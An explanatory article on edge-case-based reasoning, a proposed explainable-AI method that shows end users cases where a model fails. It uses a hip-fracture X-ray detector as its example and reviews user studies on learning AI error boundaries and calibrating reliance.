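# Edge cases as explanations: showing users where an AI model's capability ends

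## What counts as an edge case, and why do users ask to see them?

Edge-case-based reasoning is a proposed way of explaining an artificial intelligence (AI) model to its users by showing them inputs on which it fails or nearly fails, especially those where a mistake would do serious harm. It belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to humans. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Transcending XAI Algorithm Boundaries through End-User-Inspired Design*. Most XAI methods help engineers debug and improve a model, but Jin and colleagues focused on end users, people who use an AI system's output without technical knowledge of AI. End users include lay people, such as the owner of a self-driving car, and experts in other fields, such as a doctor reading an X-ray.

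### A model, its output and the correct answer

A predictive model f takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). The ground truth ỹ is the correct answer for that input, and the model is wrong whenever f(x) ≠ ỹ.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, describe a model that detects broken hips from a frontal X-ray of one hip. It is a good example because its makers examined its mistakes closely. The model learned from 45,786 such images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, of which 4,861 showed a fracture. It outputs a score, and a score above a chosen cut-off counts as "fracture". The decision boundary is the line in the space of all possible hip X-rays where the answer switches from "no fracture" to "fracture".

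Hip fractures are a leading cause of death and disability among older adults and the most commonly missed diagnosis on pelvic X-rays (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*). Late diagnosis makes the outcome worse.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked the model on 4,577 hips. To establish which were fractured, they combined the X-ray reports with later CT and MRI scans and surgical records, and allowed at least six months of follow-up. They counted 640 fractures, 585 of which surgeons had operated on. A doctor in an emergency department at night has none of this information, so she usually cannot tell whether the model's output is right.

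One way to help her is to show her other cases. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, give definitions for the usual forms of explanation by example:

- A **similar example** is the case at the smallest distance from the input, whatever the model's output on it. For the doctor, this would be the stored X-ray that most resembles the one on her screen.
- A **typical example** is the case that maximises the model's probability for a given answer: the most unmistakable fracture, as far as the model is concerned.
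- A **counterfactual example** is the closest case on which the output differs, such as a nearly identical hip that the model classes as intact.

None of these definitions involves the ground truth. A typical example is about as far as possible from the cases where the model is uncertain. A counterfactual is closer to the decision boundary, but it only shows where the output changes, and the output may be correct on both sides. The doctor could look at dozens of such examples and find a mistake only by luck.

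### Three meanings of "edge case"

People use the term "edge case" loosely. *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences* (2021), which follows designers and engineers as they plan AI products together, applies it to situations where the AI might fail or the designed behaviour may not work. Jin and colleagues, explaining why users need edge cases, describe them as rare but significant situations. In ordinary speech, an edge case is often just a close call. An input can have any one of these properties without the others.

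A borderline case lies near the model's decision boundary. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from the first pelvic X-ray, mainly because some fractures leave only subtle signs. Suppose the model correctly scores such an X-ray just above the cut-off, and the doctor orders the further scan she would have ordered anyway. The case is borderline even though it is a familiar kind of case, the model got it right, and nobody was harmed.

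An atypical case is unlike most of the data the model learned from. The Adelaide group left out every hip with implanted metal because they regarded a fracture after surgery as a distinct class of injury. That removed 18,981 of 69,344 hips, more than a quarter. An input can therefore be unlike the model's training data and still turn up at the hospital every day. The model can also handle some atypical inputs correctly. For example, a patient with Paget's disease, which thickens and deforms the bones, may have a hip broken so badly that the two ends no longer meet. The model may well correctly give that X-ray a very high fracture score.

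Another kind of edge case is a wrong output with serious consequences. For example, an elderly patient's hip X-ray looks unremarkable and the model's score is far below the cut-off. The doctor accepts the result, and the patient goes home with a fracture. A tool that flagged only low-confidence outputs would catch the faint fracture described above but miss this one. A false alarm is also an error, but it may lead to no more than an extra scan.

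Jin and colleagues illustrate their proposal with serious failures in a mock-up of a medical decision support system. In one, the model identifies a broken collarbone but misses the patient's broken ribs, and the card marks the consequence as severe. In the other, the model outputs a pelvic fracture when the patient has a fracture of the femoral neck, the short stretch of thigh bone just below the hip joint, and the consequence is marked moderate to severe. Their formal definition also requires both an error and a high risk. However, the interviews that prompted the proposal were mostly about unusual conditions, which don't necessarily involve either.

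### Why an average does not show which cases are unsafe

Giving the doctor the model's overall score would be simpler, and on that measure the hip detector is excellent. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared it with five radiologists on 400 hips, half of them fractured, using the area under the curve (AUC). For a model, the AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fractured hip higher than a randomly chosen intact one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model reached 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969. On a small set of X-rays from Stanford, in the United States, the model still reached 0.980.

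The same researchers then looked for failures and found that the model made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. At Stanford, the balance between missed fractures and false alarms at the chosen cut-off had also shifted substantially, although the AUC had hardly changed.

A model can be accurate overall and much less accurate on a subgroup. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 hips, 950 with ordinary bones and 50 with abnormal ones. If it gets 19 of the ordinary hips and 11 of the abnormal ones wrong, its accuracy is 97% overall, but 98% on ordinary bones and 78% on abnormal ones. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the model far too much on patients with abnormal bones, whose results she ought to check.

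Plain accuracy also counts every error equally. Of the 4,577 hips in the Adelaide validation set, 640 had a fracture, so a model that always returned "no fracture" would be right 86% of the time and miss every fracture.

Researchers in medical imaging call it hidden stratification when a model does much worse on some unlabelled subgroups of the data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

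Breaking the average down by age, sex or hospital helps only where somebody has recorded the property that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the patient and scan data available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that some failures follow characteristics of the image signal itself, which clinical records do not log. Developers therefore cannot use those records to break the average down by these characteristics.

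A real failed case gives the doctor something concrete to recognise. One missed fracture in a patient with Paget's disease proves that such misses happen, but she would still need the 78% figure to know how often.

### What lay people asked for in the EUCA study

The case for showing edge cases to users rests on both this reasoning and an interview study called EUCA (End-User-Centered Explainable AI). *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes the study at length, and the 2023 paper analyses it again.

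The team recruited 32 adults in Greater Vancouver over three months in 2019, through posters in libraries and community centres and through online community boards. Half were women, and their ages ranged from 19 to 73. Nobody had technical knowledge of AI, and only six used it at work or in daily life. Each person received 25 Canadian dollars for an interview that lasted 67 minutes on average.

The interviewers used paper storyboards to present four imaginary decisions: estimating the price of one's house, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a bird recognition tool. Each came with several reasons for wanting an explanation, such as calibrating trust, ensuring safety or detecting bias. The researchers call these reasons explanation goals.

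In the first round, participants said in their own words what they would want to know. In the second, they received twelve cards, each showing a different form of explanation. Some dealt with features of the input, such as "feature attribution", which shows how much each feature counts towards the output. Others showed similar, typical or counterfactual examples, or set out the model's logic as rules or a decision tree. The rest gave background on the input, the output, the training data and the model's measured performance. Participants picked and ranked the cards they found useful for each goal, and they could alter cards or sketch new ones. The researchers had written placeholder content for the cards by hand.

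The recordings came to 2,175 minutes, and the researchers labelled passages of the transcripts with codes for themes, forms and goals. Two coders working separately on one transcript at first agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.43 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). After they clarified and merged the codes, agreement on two further transcripts rose to 0.88. The 2023 paper gives the same final figure but reports that the two coders settled their scheme on the first four transcripts. On either account, the labels look reasonably dependable.

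Typical examples were unpopular. Jin and colleagues report that only seven participants clearly understood what they were, one of whom described them as "you're getting the average". Most participants mistook them for similar examples. Those who did understand them could use them well. One woman said that if the typical diabetes case was a man with quite different risk factors, she would start to wonder how well the model worked for people like her.

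Some participants wanted to see atypical examples. P27 complained that the similar and typical examples for the self-driving car gave too little information about "when the weather is different and when you're driving at night". P03 looked at the cards and objected, "I still don't know if the dog jumps out of nowhere". P03 also asked for something like a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers systematically list the ways a system can fail and the consequences of each. When asked about safety in general, participants often wanted to see how the car performed across a variety of test situations, and they worried most about extreme cases and possible accidents.

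The card counts are weak evidence of how much users wanted edge cases, because the study had no edge-case card and participants could choose one only by sketching it first. Safety also accounts for only 10 of the 248 card selections. Of those ten, nine include feature attribution, seven similar examples, six the decision tree, six the performance card, and four typical examples. The researchers did not offer counterfactual examples for this goal. People asked for edge cases in addition to the existing cards, and most seem to have managed without them, since participants judged in 231 of 279 responses across all goals that the cards they had chosen were enough.

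The evidence that users ask for edge cases is limited. Jin and colleagues attribute the request to "some participants" and give no number. Safety came up as a goal only in the car task, so the study has no answers about safety from people imagining a medical decision. It also included no domain experts such as doctors or judges, whom the researchers describe as hard to recruit. The 2022 paper extends the findings by analogy when it argues that a doctor may want to see how the AI handles a rare and fatal disease that resembles a common one.

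The wording of the task also matters. P27 mentioned weather and night driving under the goal of detecting bias, and the storyboard for that goal already included the question of whether the autopilot performs robustly "under varying road, weather, and light conditions". P03's mention of a dog is better evidence, because the only question in the safety prompt was whether the autopilot was safe and reliable.

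Such users also may not need individual cases. P19, considering the same car, liked the idea of breaking the average down into performance figures for each kind of road and weather, because they would show "how often I should be confident in rainy days". P17 wanted neither cases nor figures and would accept the car only after riding in one.

The scenarios were fictional, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that participants answered from conjecture rather than experience with AI. Interest in explanations may also be weaker outside an interview about them, since *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users’ Perspective* finds that end users do not naturally accept explanations in their daily lives. Wanting an explanation is also different from benefiting from it. In the bird task, participants chose counterfactual examples in 10 of 14 selections for telling similar species apart. One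 of them, P11, said the card would help with remembering the different features, but also said that the same kind of card would "make me remember the wrong thing".

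## How is edge-case-based reasoning defined?

Edge-case-based reasoning gives a user edge cases that meet criteria the user cares about, or a summary of those cases. Jin and colleagues proposed it in an August 2022 paper, which they revised in January 2023. They argued that existing explanations by example rely mainly on common cases, which show what a model does well but little about its limits.

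The EUCA interviews included no doctors, but a neurosurgeon in another of the group's studies wanted much the same thing. In *Towards End-User-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh quote the surgeon: "I want to see scenarios where it (AI) doesn't work". The surgeon also wanted to be able to recognise the AI's mistake, and found doing so reassuring.

### The formula

Jin and colleagues write the set of edge cases as

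E(f, x_opt) = { x_e ∈ X | C(f, x_e, x_opt) }

Here f is the model, X is the space of all possible inputs, and x_e is a single edge case. The vertical bar means "such that". x_e must meet every criterion in the list C, which either the designers or the users can choose. The optional x_opt is a query, such as the X-ray a doctor is looking at now. For the hip fracture detector, E is the set of all hip X-rays that meet the chosen criteria. Developers may find these X-rays in an archive or construct them.

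Jin and colleagues then give what they call a common choice of C, with two conditions:

Risk(x_e) > r  and  f(x_e) ≠ ỹ

The function Risk measures how bad the consequences would be if the model got x_e wrong, r is a threshold, and ỹ is the ground truth, as before. Under these conditions, a borderline or atypical input qualifies only if the model gets it wrong and the error is serious.

The two fracture cards in the mock-up present these quantities in a form a doctor can read. Each shows the model's prediction, the truth and the consequence, which is described in words such as "severe" instead of a number. On the card with the broken collarbone and ribs, the model's output is correct but incomplete, and it counts as an error because it omits the ribs.

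### Global and local edge cases

If there is no query, x_e is a global edge case and gives the user information about the model as a whole. A doctor might look through a few of these before she starts using the detector. If there is a query, x_e is a local edge case, related to that query. For example, if the detector has just returned "no fracture" for an elderly patient, a local edge case could be a similar archived X-ray on which it missed a fracture.

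Jin and colleagues also suggest a counterfactual variant, which resembles the query in every respect except that its consequences are far worse. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual example, it doesn't have to change the model's output. They describe the variant only in words. One way to formalize it would be to set r high and add a third condition, dist(x_e, x_opt) < ε, which keeps the distance between the two cases below a small number ε.

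Two cases with different consequences must differ in some respect, but the difference may lie outside the image. For example, a system might output "no fracture" for two nearly identical X-rays, one from a fit 40-year-old with a bruise and the other from an 85-year-old who lives alone and has a hidden fracture. The doctor would need to see those details to understand why the system had shown her the second X-ray. Even then, she would learn only that the detector missed a fracture in a similar hip, because nobody yet knows whether her own patient has one.

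### A worked example

The table below lists eight invented hips, each with a risk from 0 to 10. Where the detector was right, the risk is the harm a wrong output would have caused. The detector made four errors, with risks of 9, 7, 3 and 2.

| Case | Model's output | Ground truth | Risk | Selected at r = 6 | Selected at r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faint fracture, patient aged 85 living alone | No fracture | Fracture | 9 | Yes | Yes |
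| 2. Fracture in a patient with Paget's disease | No fracture | Fracture | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Intact hip, frail patient | Fracture | No fracture | 3 | No | Yes |
| 4. Intact hip, skin fold across the image | Fracture | No fracture | 2 | No | No |
| 5. Faint fracture in bone weakened by cancer | Fracture | Fracture | 10 | No | No |
| 6. Obvious fracture with displaced bone | Fracture | Fracture | 5 | No | No |
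| 7. Intact hip with arthritis | No fracture | No fracture | 2 | No | No |
| 8. Intact hip, healthy young patient | No fracture | No fracture | 1 | No | No |

With r = 6, the doctor sees the two missed fractures. Lowering r to 2.5 adds the false alarm on the frail patient. At r = 9 she sees nothing, because the risk has to be strictly greater than r. She might take the empty screen to mean that the model has no serious failures.

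Case 5 has the highest risk in the table, but no threshold will select it because the model got it right. A clinician may well want to see it. The AI might handle the rare, fatal disease in Jin and colleagues' example well, but she couldn't learn that from a set made up only of errors, because a missing case could mean either that the model got it right or that nobody tested it.

The general formula allows this because users can choose C. A clinician could drop the error condition and ask for every case with a risk above 6, which would return cases 1, 2 and 5.

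Jin and colleagues also mention replacing the strict conditions with one weighted score. They don't give weights, but suppose a case's score is its risk, plus 5 points if the model was wrong. Case 1 then scores 14 and case 2 scores 12. Case 5, the correct prediction on the cancer patient, now ranks third with 10, ahead of case 3, the false alarm on the frail patient, with 8. If an error adds 10 points instead, all four errors rank above case 5. The weight therefore determines whether the doctor sees any correct predictions.

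They also suggest treating risk and error as separate objectives. A standard way to do this is to drop any case that another case beats on one objective and at least matches on the other. That would leave only case 1, the costliest error, and case 5, the costliest case overall.

### Who sets the risk, and what does it include?

Jin and colleagues don't say who should write the Risk function or choose r, though the result depends heavily on both. A hospital might rate the false alarm in case 3 by the price of an extra scan, while the patient might care more about spending a night in the hospital.

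One option is to ask users. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of software agents that carry out tasks for people, asked participants how they saw five types of failure, each described in short scenarios. They were told that there were no right or wrong answers. That is reasonable for a study of perceptions, but some estimates of what happens after a missed fracture are clearly better than others, and hospitals can check them by following the patients.

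*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a review process that could supply such evidence. Reviewers would reconstruct each clinical AI failure and classify what triggered it, how the system produced the risk, how care was affected and what to correct. The consequence on a fracture card could come from the record of how care was affected. The process would only cover failures that somebody noticed and sent for review.

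It is also unclear what the risk number measures. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, builds on an identity that it credits to Srivastava and Sah. For a given system, the expected loss from failures is

P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F, H]

P(F) is the chance of a failure, P(H | F) is the chance that the failure leads to harm after any safeguards have acted, and E[S | F, H] is the average severity of that harm. Jin and colleagues' Risk is conditional on the failure having happened, so it leaves out P(F). It might measure severity alone or also include the chance that somebody catches the mistake. The difference matters for case 6, where a missed displaced fracture would be very harmful if untreated, but the doctor would probably see the break herself. The 5 in the table reflects this, and a rating for severity alone would be higher.

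Leaving out P(F) can also hide the weakness that does the most harm. Suppose a missed fracture like case 1 happens once in 3,000 X-rays and a false alarm like case 3 once in 100. If a risk of 9 is three times as bad as a risk of 3, the expected loss per X-ray is 0.003 for missed fractures and 0.03 for false alarms. The false alarms do ten times as much harm overall, but at r = 6 the doctor is shown none of them.

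Some harm involves no error by the model. *R-BED* counts intended behaviour and misuse as separate sources of harm. For example, the detector might correctly find no fracture in a patient's hip, but a hurried doctor might then send the patient home with a broken pelvis. The error condition would also exclude this case, although the case would be a useful warning about what the tool doesn't check.

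### Where does the ground truth come from?

The formula assumes that someone knows ỹ and can tell whether the model's output matches it, and both are harder than they look. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) based the correct answers for 32 difficult patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics, on what happened to the patients, including what surgeons found when they operated. Clinicians chose the cases for features that they expected to defeat pattern matching. The researchers gave the cases to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to see where they failed. *ClinEdge* tests AI systems rather than explaining them to users, but its results show what an edge-case set would have to deal with.

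Whether a case is an edge case depends on the model. All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, and all seven passed one. Results on the other 20 differed between systems, so each system would need its own set of edge cases. Clinicians can predict which cases are difficult, but somebody still has to run the model to find its errors.

An output can also be right for the wrong reasons. In one multiple-choice case, all seven systems picked the correct option, but three had misread the image, and the graders failed them. Checking only the chosen option would have missed these errors. Someone has to judge whether a free-text answer is acceptable as a whole. Sharma and colleagues also found that the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates. f(x_e) then has no single value, and the card would need to show how often the system fails.

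They published only four of the cases, because once an answer is public, a case mostly tests whether a system has memorised it. They may also offer testing on the hidden cases as a service, which would be another reason to withhold them. But in edge-case-based reasoning, users have to see a case for it to explain anything, so developers would need separate cases for explaining a model and for testing it.

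### Only one side of the error boundary

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = { x ∈ X | f(x) = Ω(x) }

Ω(x) is the ground truth for x. The error boundary is the edge of this scope, and under Jin and colleagues' common criteria every edge case lies outside it. From case 2 alone, a doctor can't tell how the fractures the detector misses in patients with Paget's disease differ from the ones it finds.

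A pair of similar cases, one on each side of the model's limit, would tell the user more than a single case. Software testers already use such pairs to explain where a program's behaviour changes. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, showed 27 software professionals 20 pairs, each with a short explanation by GPT-4.1. In one pair, a program that checks email addresses accepts a name with a single dot and rejects one with two dots in a row. Of the participants' ratings, 63.5% were in the top two of five categories, but they were rating the written explanations, and the study didn't compare pairs with single cases.

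Those pairs mark a change in output, which is closer to a decision boundary. A pair that marks the error boundary can have the same output on both sides. For example, the hip detector might output "no fracture" for both an intact hip and a very similar fractured one, though this is correct only for the intact hip.

The definition also doesn't specify how many cases to show. Jin and colleagues suggest summarising a large set with performance figures or another explanation method. Too much summarising would leave users with the averages that edge cases are meant to supplement.

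### How it differs from warnings about individual inputs

Several older techniques also deal with inputs that a model may handle badly. An uncertainty estimate indicates how uncertain the model's prediction is for the current input. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data. In learning to defer, a system learns which cases to pass to a human. None of these requires the ground truth for the current case, so they can help while a decision is being made. An edge-case set, however, can only contain cases with a known answer.

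These techniques also select different inputs. An uncertainty estimate misses errors that the model makes with confidence, and a detector of unusual inputs may flag the cancer patient in case 5, even though the model found the patient's fracture. The ideal monitor in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* accepts every input inside the model's scope and rejects every input outside it, regardless of how familiar or unusual the input is.

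Jin and colleagues wrote that such methods had served prediction tasks, but they overstated the case in saying that nobody had used them to explain a model's shortcomings to users. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) gave participants nine examples to teach them about the AI's capabilities compared with their own. On each one, participants answered or deferred to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. They also saw two similar examples and wrote a sentence to help them decide when to defer in future. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) had already presented uncertainty as something to communicate to people in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. The 2022 proposal's explicit threshold on how serious an error is seems more distinctive.

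### Has anyone built it?

Jin and colleagues propose edge-case-based reasoning as one of four ideas and test only one of the others, a measure of how well explanations help users verify a model's decisions. For edge-case-based reasoning, they offer formulas and a mock-up but no working algorithm or user study. They call their solutions preliminary and leave better ones to future work.

No one seems to have implemented edge-case-based reasoning under that name since. The authors' research group at Simon Fraser University still lists the paper as a technical report in *Publications about 'Explainable AI (XAI)'*, last updated in July 2026, and the list includes no follow-up that builds the method. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (October 2026) suggested galleries of failure cases as one idea for making users more careful, but warned that users who already trust a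 model are unlikely to look for its faults. When their group built a gallery of similar patients for a cancer treatment tool, the people who had helped develop the tool liked it, but broader audiences didn't use it.

Related work has continued under other names. For example, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines how to teach people the failure patterns of language models and includes a study with 20 participants.

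## How could seeing a failure change a user's decisions?

Although edge-case-based reasoning is untested, there is evidence about most of the steps it depends on. Suppose a doctor looks at a card showing that the hip detector missed a fracture in a patient with Paget's disease. For the card to help a later patient, five things have to happen:

1. The doctor sees the case and believes it.
2. She draws a lesson of the right breadth, such as "the detector is unreliable on bones deformed by Paget's disease".
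3. She recognises that a later patient's X-ray falls under that lesson.
4. She withholds reliance, meaning that she doesn't act on the detector's output for that patient.
5. She has a better option than the detector's answer, such as her own reading or a CT scan.

Any of these can go wrong on its own. She may never open the collection of failures. She may decide that the failure was a one-off, or that the detector doesn't work on elderly hips at all. She may not notice that the next patient's disease is at an early stage, or she may notice but still accept the output at the end of a long shift. And if she overrules the detector, her own reading may be worse.

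Users may need persuading that a model really failed. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed participants how ChatGPT had done on a maths problem and included a screenshot of its answer, because some of its mistakes were hard to believe. Even with the screenshot, participants who saw a failure got a comprehension question wrong more often than those who saw a success.

### Can people learn where an AI fails?

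*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours move along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin makes a recommendation. A player who accepts it earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. A player who presses "compute" instead gets the right answer but earns nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%.

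The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. To score well, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong. The compute button also gave them a safe alternative every time, which a doctor doesn't have. Each version of the game had 25 players, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would for people in general.

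On average, players got closer to the best possible score as they played. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She later overruled it on the blue ones but made another mistake on a red one, and only then realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Bansal and colleagues call her first lesson over-fitted because it was too narrow. Learning to distrust Marvin on all small shapes would have been over-generalised.

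Players learned simple error boundaries more easily. They scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because players had more possible patterns to consider.

The researchers also varied how random the errors were. The table shows the four versions and the average result of accepting Marvin's advice, calculated from the payoffs.

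| Marvin's error rate inside the pattern | Error rate outside it | Average result of accepting inside | Average result of accepting outside | Players choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100%, with more lapses |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

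Players could still learn the pattern in Marvin's errors when Marvin was sometimes right within it, but they learned very little once Marvin also made occasional errors outside it. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting Marvin's recommendations outside the pattern was then worth only a cent on average, so players lost little by being too cautious. Still, the result suggests edge cases will help most when a model's errors are concentrated in a group that users can recognise.

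Errors that follow a pattern can also look random if the user can't see what sets them apart. Bansal and colleagues point out that two cases may look identical to a person but differ for the model. If the detector fails on X-rays with a kind of image noise the doctor can't see, she won't recognise the next such X-ray, however many examples she has studied.

The players found out straight away whether each decision was right, and nobody selected which errors they saw. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a clean error boundary from many rounds of feedback, but not that they can learn one from a few cards.

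### How far do people stretch a single failure?

Marvin's objects had only a few features, but someone who sees a language model fail on one question has to guess what that means for thousands of others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people make this guess the human generalization function. It is written b(x | x′, f) and represents a person's belief, after seeing how model f answered question x′, that the model will answer question x correctly.

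To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change them, and ended up with 18,972 examples.

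Across 10,000 pairs of questions, the trained model predicted that beliefs were more likely to change after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). That is mildly encouraging for a technique built on failures. But if most pairs produce no change in belief, a failure chosen without much thought will probably teach users little beyond the case itself.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a success. In one example, Llama-2 kept track of football players swapping positions and then failed an almost identical puzzle. The researchers estimated how well people's expectations would match eight models' actual performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who would rely on a model only when 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379,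 though the best model scored only 0.392. These figures are based on simulated beliefs, and all eight models are now old.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people make such mistakes because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave 414 school maths problems to an August 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got 82% right, and it did about as well on the problems that people found hard as on those they found easy. But participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. A failure on an easy problem also lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one.

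Newer models can still fail at tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5, the best of the six, solved nine puzzles, while three people averaged 96%. The models tended to succeed on different puzzles, so what a user learns about one model may not apply to another.

An absurd edge case is memorable, but it may lead users to think the whole system is useless. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was accurate overall. Some of the answers were understandable misreadings of the question, and others were mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

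However, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that errors on easy tasks put users off more than errors on hard ones. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors as long as it is clear, and here the pattern followed the size of the diagram. If so, strange failures discourage users less when they can see what the failures have in common.

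Seeing more errors lowered bids less than one might expect, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. If participants had taken the demonstration at face value, the chance to use the tool would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. They had to write their own prompts when bidding, so doubts about their own skill may explain some of the gap between their bids and these values.

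*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this kind of caution directly. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after each of ten rounds per task. They adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, requires.

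They also carried their impressions over to unrelated tasks. A participant who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't change people's beliefs about how a model will do on other questions. One difference is that Vafa and colleagues' participants saw a single answer from an unnamed model, whereas Biswas and colleagues' participants spent ten rounds with the same assistant. People may therefore infer too little from one failure and too much from a run of failures. A card stating which cases the failure does and doesn't extend to might help with both problems.

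### Does the user act on the lesson, and should she?

Users who know that an AI is unreliable may still not stop relying on it in time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams, each with two AI teammates. The AIs could answer some questions without asking anyone, and a wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One team asked to do so immediately after an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

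Teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than the ideal moment and only 9% at the right time. They made the other 18% too early, by almost ten questions on average. Muting still helped eight of the nine teams, and together the teams gained 79% of the points they would have gained with perfect foresight. But muting silenced the AI on its strong topics as well as its weak ones.

Users also compare the AI's ability with their own. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants handed over more decisions when they thought the assistant was accurate, and fewer when they felt confident in their own ability. A doctor who knows that the detector struggles with Paget's disease may still accept its output, perhaps rightly, if she finds such X-rays even harder.

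This matters because people often perform worse than the AI they work with. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same studies and found that only ten had told any participants the correct answer after each case. Results tended to be better in those ten, although no study had directly compared giving feedback with withholding it.

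Such feedback lets users learn about their own accuracy as well as the AI's. The doctor can't tell from a card with a failed case how she would have done on that X-ray, but she could find out by reading it herself before she sees the answer.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and 60 of its 100 errors fall in one error region of 120 cases. The AI is then right on half the cases in that region and about 95% of the other 880. A user who has learned to recognize the region decides those 120 cases herself and accepts the AI's answer on the rest.

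If she is right 75% of the time in the region, she gets 90 of the 120 cases right and the total rises to 930. If she is right 40% of the time, she gets 48 right and the total falls to 888. In the second case, the AI would have done better without her, even though she drew the correct lesson and acted on it.

The total changes by n(h − a), where n is the number of cases the user takes over, h is her accuracy on them and a is the AI's. In this region, she has to be right more than half the time for the total to rise. If she is right 75% of the time but recognises only half the cases in the region, and the AI's error rate is the same in that half, she gains 15 instead of 30.

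Suppose she also applies the lesson to 180 other cases that only look similar. The AI would get 171 of these right, but she gets 135 right at her 75% accuracy. She loses 36 correct decisions, more than the 30 she gained in the region, and the total falls to 894.

### Which result should a study measure?

Studies commonly measure trust ratings, reliance, team accuracy or error anticipation. The example shows how far these measures can diverge. The table assumes that the user takes over exactly the cases where she predicts an AI error.

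| User | Cases where she relies on the AI | Correct predictions of whether the AI is right | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Takes over the region, right 75% of the time | 880 | 900 | 930 |
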